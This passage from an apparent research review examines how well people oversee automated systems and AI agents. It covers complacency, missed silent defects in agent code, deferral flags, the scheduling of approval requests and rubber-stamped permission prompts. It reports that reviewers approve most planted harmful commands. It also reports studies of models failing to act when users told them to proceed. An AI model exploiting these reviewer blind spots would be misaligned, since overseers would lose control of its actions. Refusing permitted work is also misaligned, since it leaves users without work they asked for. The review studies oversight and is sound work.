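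Some researchers object to the concept of complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove that someone was complacent, because even a person who checks exactly as often as they should will miss some. For example, an overseer who checks one silent step in ten, because the stakes don't justify checking more, will miss about 90% of the silent errors. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that standard models of monitoring assume this kind of trade-off between the value of information and what it takes to get it.

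The objection applies to much of the evidence. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, researchers have often measured only whether people missed a failure or noticed it late. The 1993 experiment compared two groups but did not compare either with an ideal amount of checking. Its results would look the same if the people whose automation's reliability stayed constant had checked about as much as the risk warranted and the others had checked too much.

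In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called complacency a folk model, meaning a label that restates the failure without explaining it. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* favors the terms "reliance" and "compliance" because they describe what people do without implying a cause.

The two agents in the earlier example show why the cause of complacency matters. Someone who thinks their agent asks for feedback on 80% of its errors, when it asks on only 30%, will check too little and so count as complacent. But they may be attentive and reasoning correctly from a false belief, so a reminder to pay attention would do little. They need to learn how often the agent is wrong when it doesn't ask.

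### Waiting for a request to take over

Drivers of partly automated cars face a more dangerous version of this. Some cars steer and brake by themselves but request help when they reach a situation they can't handle, signaling the driver to take over within a few seconds. Drivers who come to expect this take-over request before every hazard may not react to one the car hasn't detected.

In a study published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track until it met an obstacle that it wasn't going to avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed into the obstacle while looking at it. Neither reminders to watch the road nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented these crashes. An eye tracker would have counted these drivers as attentive, since they saw the obstacle, but they apparently expected the car to deal with it.

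Drivers can also discount a system so heavily that its silence no longer affects them. In an experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, people watching road scenes ignored the warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable. The paper also mentions a simulator study in which a system with false alarms worked better than a perfect one, because people who had learned to ignore it were less affected when it missed a critical event. This fits Dixon and colleagues' finding that false alarms reduce reliance. But both papers concern warnings to people already doing the task, and a driver who has handed over the steering has more to catch up on.

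### Silent defects in an agent's code

The closest evidence on coding agents comes from the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*. Each of the 36 programmers used an agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the automatic checks caught in two others, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the last two. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent before handing it in.

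They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they failed to fix (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, at 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round of tasks and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did something beyond running the required checks, but in 23 of those the extra step was generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or telling the agent to check its work. One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A programmer could reasonably test it with cancelled charges and see nothing wrong. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero.

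In 35 cases the programmers produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. In four more, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Most failures therefore came from not knowing where to look. Skill seems to have helped, as beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

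Programmers had a better sense of how thoroughly they had checked than of whether the code was right. The sixteen who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. They gave this rating at the end of each task, so finding a bug might have raised it. Programmers also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught a defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but they must have spent some of that time fixing it.

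A visible failure may make people more suspicious of the agent for a short time. When a silent defect came in the next task after a visible failure, programmers fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1%). *Looks Fine to Me* interprets this to mean that vigilance may fade after a single success. If so, an overseer could go back to trusting an agent's silence almost as soon as the agent stops making obvious mistakes.

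This result is fragile, however. The 11 tasks came from six people, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). The silent defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with catch rates from 8% to 75%, although the difference remained after an adjustment for this. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. The paper reports that people caught 40% of the 35 silent defects that came after a visible failure, which is 14, but the two groups contain only 13 catches. If the missing catch belongs to the smaller group, that group's catch rate doubles to 18%.

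Seeing a visible failure didn't help people catch silent defects overall, either. They caught 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. But this comparison is also confounded, because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

The catch rate changed more between rounds, rising from 28% to 51% after the programmers saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had actually performed. They had learned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. Overseers similarly need to know that a system can be wrong even when it asks nothing. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and there was no comparison group that went without the feedback. Passing a check is also stronger reassurance than hearing nothing, so these programmers may have been more confident than if the agent had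 simply finished without asking a question.

### When the system marks what it is unsure about

Some systems hand uncertain cases to a person, which researchers call deferral. Others answer everything but flag low-confidence answers. In both designs, the remaining answers look safer by comparison.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras showed an animal. An AI model had deferred on all 80 photographs, but participants were told so for only half. When they saw only the message that the model had deferred, they were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% when they saw no message. Bondi and colleagues think people expected photographs labelled as deferred to be difficult and concentrated harder, though they didn't record how long people spent on each one.

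The result could also come from how participants treated the photographs without a message. They didn't know that the model had deferred on every photograph. Since some carried a notice of deferral, participants may have assumed that the others were easy and looked at them less carefully. In that case the messages would have done harm as well as good. A group that never saw any messages would have shown whether this happened. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their exact results to hold for other data or for people with more expertise.

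Doctors and other clinicians responded differently in an experiment reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). The 259 participants read about patients with acute breathing problems and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They judged three patients without AI and then six with it. For some participants, the AI gave a prediction for every disease. For others, it withheld the predictions that were likely to be wrong and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician.

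Clinicians who saw the wrong predictions made the right treatment decision 50% of the time, against 62% without AI. Deferral raised this to 55%. But clinicians failed to give a needed treatment in 42% of cases when the AI deferred, compared with 31% when they worked without it. Their rate of unnecessary treatment hardly changed (41% against 40%). Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the patient didn't have the disease, although everyone in that group had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Or the predictions still on display may have made the other diseases come to mind more easily.

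The deferrals may not have caused the rise in missed treatments. The cases without AI always came first, and missed treatments rose by about as much among clinicians who saw the wrong predictions (to 41%) as among those who saw the deferrals. Something about the later cases, such as tiredness, might have made both groups less inclined to treat. Still, the experiment is a warning that people can interpret a request for their judgement as an answer. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 points among those who had, but this comparison was exploratory and the experienced group also included more physicians.

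When a system flags its low-confidence outputs, the flags may also affect how people treat the outputs without them. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues gave 130 online workers 18 seconds at a time to correct a classifier's labels on 15 animal pictures. A yellow border marked low confidence and a green one high confidence. Every wrong label had a yellow border, so the workers could safely have ignored the labels with green borders.

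Some people corrected only the yellow pictures. Others noticed that the green labels were always right but still checked them. One "didn't trust it" and "ended up checking all the pictures anyway". This wasn't unreasonable, because each person saw about 50 green labels over the whole experiment, and 50 correct labels in a row are still compatible with an error rate of around 6%. They also lost 25 cents for every mistake.

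Harris and colleagues found that people corrected slightly fewer errors when the classifier's mistakes were all on animals it had never learned to recognise (4.25 out of 5) than when they were on cats and dogs (4.57). They suggest that flags which made obvious sense may have led to complacency. But the classifier flagged every error as doubtful, so misplaced trust in unflagged pictures can't explain the errors people missed.

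People seem to notice whether the absence of a flag means anything, at least when the correct answer is easy to see. *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, by Meyers, Murry and colleagues, compared a classifier whose confidence matched its accuracy fairly well with one that showed high confidence even when it was wrong. People who had worked with the better-matched classifier were much more likely to write that it was accurate when it was confident, and less likely to call it unreliable. These written impressions don't measure how many errors people caught. The workers could also check the classifier's labels as they worked, because anyone can tell at a glance whether a picture shows a cat. A developer would need far longer to learn whether an agent's unflagged changes to a database are reliable.

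## At what point in a task should the system ask?

Asking about every step wears out an agent's overseer, but if the agent never asks, the overseer has to find its errors alone. Most research on when to ask weighs the burden of an interruption against the likely value of the overseer's answer.

### Weighing a question against a guess

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a Microsoft email assistant called LookOut. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked whether they did, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, whichever had the highest expected value.

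Suppose the possible outcomes have these values (the numbers are invented):

| | User wants the appointment | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, acting is worth p, asking is worth 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p), and doing nothing is worth 0.4p + (1 − p). The assistant should do nothing when p is below about 43%, ask when it is between about 43% and 78%, and act when it is higher.

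Both thresholds depend on what the user is doing. If the user is concentrating on something else, a question might be worth 0.2 less in both columns. Asking is then never the best choice, and the assistant should act whenever p is above about 63%. More disruptive interruptions can therefore lead the assistant to act on a guess it would otherwise have checked, which is fine for a calendar entry that the user can delete. For an action such as deleting a folder of backups, an unwanted deletion might be worth −20 instead of 0. With the original values for asking, the assistant should then act without asking only if it is at least 99% sure.

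Horvitz also had to decide when LookOut should offer help. He timed how long people read a message before turning to their calendar, and found that they spent longer reading longer messages, up to a point. LookOut therefore waited before offering help.

### Breaks in the overseer's own work

A badly timed interruption can spoil the work it interrupts. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit who stopped their preflight checklist to talk to air traffic control. They never resumed it, took off with the flaps in the wrong position, and crashed.

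In McFarlane's experiment, 36 people played a video game in which they caught diplomats jumping from a building. During each round of four and a half minutes, they also had to answer 80 small matching puzzles, each of which hid the game while the game kept running. In one version, the puzzles appeared immediately. In another, they arrived in batches every 25 seconds, and in a third, the computer held them back until few diplomats were in the air. In the fourth, the screen flashed to announce a puzzle and the player decided when to switch to it.

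Letting players decide when to be interrupted worked best overall. Interrupting them immediately was slightly better only in that they dealt with the puzzles sooner. The number of puzzles they got wrong also differed significantly between the methods, so the timing of a request can affect the quality of the answer as well as the work it interrupts.

A permission prompt resembles the version in which players decided when to respond, because a developer can finish a paragraph before answering. But the agent is idle until the developer answers, so they have a reason to give the quickest answer, which is "yes".

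If the system has to choose when to ask, a natural break in the task is a good candidate. Pupils widen as mental effort increases, and Bailey and Iqbal, in *Understanding Changes in Mental Workload during Execution of Goal-Directed Tasks*, used this to test whether effort drops between parts of a task. Iqbal, Adamczyk and colleagues (2005), in *Towards an Index of Opportunity*, found that it does. An earlier report on the work, *Understanding Changes in Mental Workload during Task Execution* (2004), adds that effort drops further at larger breaks.

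These are breaks in the person's work, but an agent's requests usually follow breaks in its own. A coding agent may finish its plan while its overseer is halfway through debugging something else. Lower effort also suggests only that an interruption will do less harm, not that people examine a command more carefully at such moments.

### Spacing checks over a long task

Horvitz's rule deals with one decision at a time. In a long task the decisions affect each other, because an unnoticed error in step 3 can ruin steps 4 to 16. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out how to space the checks so that such a task takes the least time.

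In an initial study, eight people supervised commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and filling an online shopping cart with pizza ingredients. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Most checked whether the final result looked right and, if it didn't, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid everything from that point.

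The model puts a time on each part of this routine. Suppose the overseer has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time still to come is:

- the time to confirm the result at step j;
- plus, if everything is right, the expected time from step j to the end;
- plus, for each step m where the first error might be, the probability of that error times the time to find it, explain it, redo the work and finish from there.

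If every step takes the same time to inspect and redo, this is

T(i, j) = C + P·V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [(m − i)D + K + (j − m + 1)R + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every m from i + 1 to j. C is the time to confirm, D the time to inspect one step, K the time to explain the correction, and R the time to redo one step. P is the probability that all the steps since i are right, and Q(m) is the probability that the first error is at step m. V(x) is the shortest expected time from step x to the end, which means T(x, k) for the best choice of next check k. After the final check has passed, V is zero.

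The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task because the best place for each check depends on the checks after it. Zhou and colleagues leave out K when choosing checkpoints because someone has to explain each error no matter when it is found.

### A two-step example

Take a task with two steps, each of which the agent gets right 90% of the time. Let C, D and R all equal 1 and leave out K. If step 1 is already confirmed, the overseer has to confirm step 2, and one time in ten they must also inspect it, have it redone and check again:

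V(1) = 1 + 0.1 × (2 + V(1)), so V(1) = 1.33.

Now suppose that the overseer checks only at the end. An error in step 1 means inspecting one step and redoing two. An error in step 2 means inspecting two and redoing one. Either way that adds three units, and then the overseer carries on from the last correct step:

T = 1 + 0.1 × (3 + T) + 0.09 × (3 + 1.33), so T = 1.88.

If they check after each step instead, an error in step 1 adds only two units, but every run needs at least two checks:

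T = 1 + 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × (2 + T), so T = 2.67.

One check at the end is clearly quicker. At 50% accuracy, however, the same calculation gives 8.5 units for one check at the end and 8 for checking each step, so the extra check is only just worthwhile.

The middle check adds one unit whenever step 1 is right and saves one unit whenever either step is wrong. It saves that unit because the agent doesn't do step 2 after a bad step 1, and the overseer doesn't have to inspect step 1 again after a bad step 2. If each step has accuracy p, the check is therefore worthwhile when 1 − p² is greater than p, which is true when p is below about 62%.

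### Does it work with people?

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent through shopping (8 steps), image editing (12 steps) and a cooking game (16 steps), once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The researchers put the error in the same place both times.

Intermediate checks cut the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or 13.54%. People saved about 29% of their time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when it came late. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 people (81%) said they preferred intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks had disrupted their work.

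The time saved was mostly time spent waiting for the agent, whose execution took up 78% of the average session. Intermediate checks made diagnosis 17% faster, but this saved only about four seconds because diagnosis was a small part of the session, and people spent more total time confirming. So the schedule may not have reduced the overseers' own work at all. Each confirmation was 38% shorter, though, since people had fewer steps to think about at once, and participants said that diagnosing an error was less confusing when they knew roughly where to look.

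In practice, people would probably also save less than the 13.54%, because that figure seems to come only from runs that contained an error. At the accuracies in the model (87.5% per step for shopping, 91% for image editing and 93% for the game), about a third of runs would contain no errors, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs.

The number of checks seems to matter more than their exact position. In a simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared their model's schedule with checks placed at random. Too few or too many random checks were slow, but the best random policy was only slightly slower than the schedule. That makes sense when all the steps are alike. When the researchers made four consecutive steps much less reliable than the rest, the schedule had more checks there.

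### What if the agent is more accurate?

The study used the accuracies of 2025 agents, which would have finished only about a third of its tasks without a mistake. Agents now get far more of their steps right, so the best schedule has fewer checks. For a simulated 16-step task, the model's schedule had a check after nearly every step when per-step accuracy was 70% or less, and only one check, at the end, when it was 99%. At 99%, about 15% of runs would still contain an error, but finding and fixing it afterwards takes less time on average than checking along the way.

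A rough formula shows how far apart the checks should be in longer tasks. If the agent gets a small share e of its steps wrong, a gap of n steps contains an error with probability of about ne. When it does, the overseer inspects about half the gap and the agent redoes about half. Adding the time for one confirmation and minimising the total per step gives

n ≈ √(2C ÷ [e(D + R)]).

With the times from that simulation (10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one), the agent should ask about every 4 steps at 91% accuracy, every 12 at 99% and every 39 at 99.9%. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors should ask about a third as often. But people also give better agents longer tasks. If the task also grows tenfold, the overseer gets about three times as many requests as before.

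The analysis so far considers only time. An agent that deletes the wrong folder once in 1,000 steps may still need to ask before every deletion, because the lost work might be impossible to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. They also expect the purpose of routine checks to shift from catching mistakes to preventing complacency among overseers as errors become rare. But checks that almost never find an error may not keep overseers vigilant, since people often miss rare targets.

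Overseers may disagree with how often the system asks. Participants considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, but the agent often failed at it, so the model scheduled more checks than they thought necessary. One participant compared the agent to a new employee, whose intermediate work they would want to see until it had been right several times.

### What if the overseer misses the error?

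In the model, a check always finds an error if there is one. But the eight people who inspired the model failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 runs. In three of those runs, they had noticed that something was wrong but expected the agent to fix it later.

Imperfect checks weaken the case for asking often. In the two-step task at 50% accuracy, checking each step was slightly quicker. If the final check still finds every error but the middle check misses some, checking both steps is quicker only when the middle check catches more than 75% of errors. Each time it misses one, the overseer has spent time on the check and the agent's work on step 2 is still wasted. The threshold would be higher if the overseer trusted the middle check and so looked for the error in step 2 first.

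If the catch rate also falls with each request, extra checks can let more errors through. Return to 90% accuracy, and suppose that the overseer catches 80% of errors at the first request and 60% at the second. With one check at the end, 19% of runs contain an error and the overseer misses a fifth of those, which is 3.8% of runs. With a check after each step, there are two ways to miss one (leaving out runs where the overseer has already corrected something):

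- step 1 is wrong and both checks miss it: 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8%;
- step 1 is right, step 2 is wrong and the second check misses it: 0.09 × 0.4 = 3.6%.

That makes 4.4%, so the overseer misses more errors despite doing twice as many checks. If they had caught 80% of errors both times, the figure would have been 2.2%. The extra request helps only if the second check catches at least 65%.

Nobody has measured a drop as steep as 20 points from one request to the next. In Anthropic's planted-command test, the fall from 17% to 5% took 50 prompts. But a slower fall still matters when the agent can't undo an action. Later checks can find an error in a shopping list, whereas the overseer has only one chance to stop the agent from deleting the backups. If the requests themselves caused the fall, 50 routine prompts before the deletion would make the overseer about two thirds less likely to stop it.

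A low catch rate also changes Horvitz's calculation, which assumes that users know what they want, as they usually do when the question is about an appointment. Suppose instead that the overseer approves 86% of unwanted deletions, as the testers did with the planted commands. If an unwanted deletion is worth −20, asking about one is then worth about −17 instead of 0.7. Asking is then never the best choice, however confident the agent is, and the agent should leave the backups alone unless it is at least 97% sure that the user wants them deleted.

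Zhou and colleagues propose that an agent learn when to ask by starting from a benchmark estimate of its accuracy, then raising the estimate after each success and lowering it after each failure. An error that the overseer misses would count as a success. A careless overseer would therefore raise the agent's estimate, and the agent would ask them less often. Occasional independent checks of finished work would give a better estimate.

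### Which actions deserve a request?

So far the steps have mostly been interchangeable, but people don't want an agent to ask equally about everything. For Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can handle files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. After each one they gave ratings from 1 to 5, with these averages:

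| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted to be asked first | Wanted to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

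Students trusted the agent least with the email and felt much more strongly that it should ask first, although the researchers had classed the assignment as the task with the highest stakes. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that whether an action is irreversible and visible to other people matters more than how high the stakes are.

Irreversibility is a doubtful explanation, because the researchers classed the assignment task as irreversible too. The clearer difference is who took the final step. The agent sent the email itself, but in the assignment task it only told students which file to submit, and they could check its answer before acting. Reversibility may well matter, but comparing these two tasks can't separate its effect from that of leaving the last step to the person. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differ in several ways and that everyone did them in the same order.

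Another possible cause of the lower trust is that students thought the agent had done a worse job on the email than on any other task. That doesn't explain as easily why they wanted it to ask, since they rated its success on the schedule second lowest, and few wanted a request there.

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first. One said they had told it to send the email but still expected it to stop first. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning people accept the quality of the work but wish the agent had asked permission first. Students had a milder form of this reaction to the schedule, with 8 of the 20 surprised that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for. A short notice would probably have been enough there.

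Students' wish to be asked was about two points higher for the email than for the other tasks, but their wish to check the result didn't differ significantly between tasks. Some students may have wanted the final say more than a chance to look for mistakes. People who want to be asked may not check carefully when they are. In Yan's experiment, people who had written rules telling an assistant to ask them went on to approve two thirds of the oversteps it asked about.

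### Asking too much or too little

Users can also tell an agent when to ask. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) studied how users' trust changes when the agent doesn't follow their instructions. Thirty students and professionals read records of an agent helping a user with tasks such as study sessions and grocery shopping over a simulated week. The user had told the agent either to get approval first or to go ahead alone. The agent sometimes followed this instruction and sometimes didn't, but its work was always correct. Participants imagined being the user and rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 5 at three points in the week.

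Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent ignored the instruction after following it, and rose by 1.27 when the agent went back to following it. In one record, the agent obeyed, disobeyed and obeyed again. Average trust ended at 3.43, a full point below where it started, even though participants thought the agent's last action was entirely appropriate.

Needless questions lowered trust as well. One participant wrote of an agent with permission to act alone: "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice". So the effect of a request depends partly on what the overseer has said before. An approval request that seems considerate to one person can seem like a failure to listen if the overseer has already given permission.

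People seem to forgive an unnecessary question more readily than an unauthorised action. Oh and colleagues made participants choose between an agent that followed the user's instruction but did slightly flawed work and one that ignored the instruction but did perfect work. When the user had required approval, 68.3% chose the obedient agent, which asked first. When the user had told the agent to go ahead alone, only 15.0% chose the obedient agent, and the rest chose the one that asked anyway.

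The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent that acts alone, because its flawed work is already done, whereas the user can fix a flawed proposal before anything happens if the agent asks first. Participants may have been choosing the less troublesome mistake, with little thought about whether the agent should have asked. They were also reading about interruptions rather than experiencing them, which must make an unnecessary question seem less bothersome than it is.

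The study also tested whether people would rather have help later. Only 26.7% would accept correct work that competed with what they were doing, but 97.8% would accept work done overnight, even if they had to correct it in the morning. Even when the immediate help took just ten minutes to review and didn't interfere with anything else, 64.4% preferred to wait. This fits the older research on interruptions. But if an agent works all night and asks for review only in the morning, an early mistake could spoil hours of work. One participant who preferred immediate help explained, "I cannot correct it midway if it takes the wrong direction".

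Current agents are not very good at judging when users want to be asked. Oh and colleagues ran nine models through simulated week-long scenarios. The best performer, Claude Opus 5, went as far as the user wanted, and no further, in about 52% of cases. When the user had told the agent to go ahead, the models made no valid attempt to act 77% of the time, and Opus 5 made none 46% of the time. Some of those failures may have come from a lack of ability rather than excessive caution, and the main tests ran with the models' reasoning switched off.

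Developers could easily miss this problem if they relied on AI models to evaluate their agents. When Oh and colleagues had two language models rate how much a user would trust each agent, the ratings correlated strongly with the quality of the agent's work (0.70) but only weakly with whether it asked when the user wanted it to (0.23). Human participants lowered their ratings sharply when an agent ignored a single instruction, even if its work was correct.

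## Does the form of a request change how carefully it is reviewed?

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Anthropic takes this to mean that people scrutinise plans more and often approve single actions by reflex. If that is right, an agent could get a more careful review just by changing the form of its requests.

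### Why do people reject so many plans?

Plans probably get more attention than shell commands because each plan is new text about the developer's own project, while one shell command looks much like earlier ones. But people may also send a plan back because reading it helped them work out what they wanted, or because they changed their minds. They have much less reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder.

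*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how common such rejections could be. In the study, 180 people reviewed an AI assistant's recommendations for everyday decisions, such as which smart lock to buy. Two thirds of the recommendations contained a planted error. Half of the participants first answered questions from the assistant. The other half asked for changes to 39% of the recommendations that contained no planted error. The match with Anthropic's figure is a coincidence, but the result shows that people can reject 39% of proposals without finding any mistakes.

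Reviewers can reject a proposal because of where they think it came from. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied air traffic controllers who sometimes rejected their own earlier solutions when they believed automation had produced them.

The two percentages also count different things. A task usually has one plan but many commands. If a developer refuses each command with a probability of 3%, the chance that they refuse at least one of 16 is

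1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%.

The developer might object to something just as often per task with either form of request. The real figure is probably lower, because refusals likely cluster in a few sessions. Developers who turn on plan mode have also chosen to review plans, and the plans may contain more to disagree with.

An experimenter could settle much of this by planting the same error in both forms. Some developers would review a plan whose seventh step deletes the backups, and others would review the deletion command on its own. Those reviewing the plan might well miss the error more often, since it would be one line in a page of sensible steps. Experiments with airline pilots suggest that people are bad at noticing unwanted extras in a proposal they otherwise expect.

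### Pilots who approve what the automation proposes

In aviation, management by consent means that the automation can't act until the pilot agrees. *Automation management strategies* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred this arrangement to automation that acts on its own, mostly because it keeps them in control. Their preference shifted towards letting the automation act on its own when they were short of time, had a heavy workload or considered the task unimportant.

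Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well pilots use this control. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, and each descent contained a different conflict that should have made them object. In some, the instruction itself made no sense; Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, give the example of an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In others, the instruction made sense, but the automation would carry it out in a way the pilot didn't expect or want.

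Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly when the problem was how the automation would carry out the instruction, and worst when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation and the difficulty of predicting its actions.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why extra actions are easy to miss. Pilots in automated cockpits tend to check only the readings that should change if the system is doing what they asked. For example, when a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits already entered for the descent. A pilot who expects only the runway to change has no reason to look at the altitude limits.

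Pilots can miss an error even when it is visible on the screen. Olson describes a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page showing an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. In another simulator study, software loaded the controllers' instructions into the flight computer automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice that an instruction to descend would make them climb. Perhaps entering an altitude by hand prompts a pilot to compare it with the current one in a way that pressing "accept" doesn't.

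Distrusting the automation didn't protect the pilots either. Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), found that poor detection was associated with high trust in air traffic control but low trust in the automation. The second result is surprising, since pilots who distrust a system should have more reason to check it. They may have used it less and so been worse at predicting its behaviour, though this is a guess.

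A coding agent can make the same kind of mistake if its command to copy the customer records also deletes the originals. The developer who reads the prompt will probably check that it names the right database and records. A request that separately listed everything the developer hadn't asked for would direct their attention to the part pilots tended to miss.

### Options, questions and a judgement of one's own

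An overseer can answer a yes-or-no request without thinking about any alternative, but has to compare options if the agent offers, for example, two ways to free up disk space. The closest experiment tested explanations rather than requests. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared the usual explanations, which cover only the AI's choice, with ones that contrast it with the choice a person would probably make. The contrastive explanations improved people's own decision-making skills without making their decisions less accurate.

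That is encouraging for requests with options, but it doesn't measure how many bad actions people stop. A list of options can also leave out the best answer, which may be to do nothing. If both of the agent's options for freeing up disk space delete the backups, the developer may compare them carefully and still lose the backups.

Turning a statement into a question seems to help people find flaws. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had about 200 people judge whether statements were logically valid. Some received an AI's verdict with an explanation, some the AI's reasoning reframed as a question, and some no feedback. People who got questions were the most accurate on flawed statements. According to the MIT Media Lab, they also felt more need to check other sources before making up their minds.

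People could detect more flawed statements because their judgement is sharper or because they are more suspicious of everything, and only sharper judgement is an increase in sensitivity. The system that asked the questions also had information about where the flaw was likely to be, whereas a coding agent can't ask a pointed question about a bug it has overlooked. *Questions* (2025) proposes a more general "reflection machine", which would use a set of Socratic question types to make people think about a pending decision and the machine's recommendation, but it doesn't test whether this design improves decisions.

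Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the first design, people made their own choice and could revise it after seeing the AI's. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it. For comparison, other people immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation, sometimes with the AI's confidence.

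When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw its suggestion at once. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw it at once. But people who had no AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, so forcing removed less than half of the harm from the wrong suggestions.

Accuracy over all the meals was 57% with forcing and 56% without, which was not a significant difference. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and about 72% without. They may therefore have rejected some good suggestions along with the bad ones. But objections to wrong suggestions rose by 16 percentage points, while accuracy on right ones apparently fell by only about 5, so people probably got somewhat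 better at telling them apart.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so their experiment is not evidence that asking for a judgement first works better than a pause. An approval request also differs from the experiment's suggestions about carbohydrates, because a developer who sees "delete this folder?" has already seen the agent's answer. To get an independent judgement, the agent would have to ask something like "which of these folders can be deleted?" before revealing its own choice.

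### Doubtful wording and changing appearance

People can also take cues from an answer's wording about how much to check it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from an AI system that was right on only four. In one group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". A second group saw impersonal expressions of doubt ("It's not clear, but it seems"), and a third saw none.

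When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people's agreement with it fell from 80.9% to 74.8%, and the accuracy of their final answers rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal expressions of doubt had smaller, statistically insignificant effects in the same direction. People who had no AI got 74.2% right, mostly by searching the web, so the first-person wording made up for most of the accuracy lost by using a very unreliable system.

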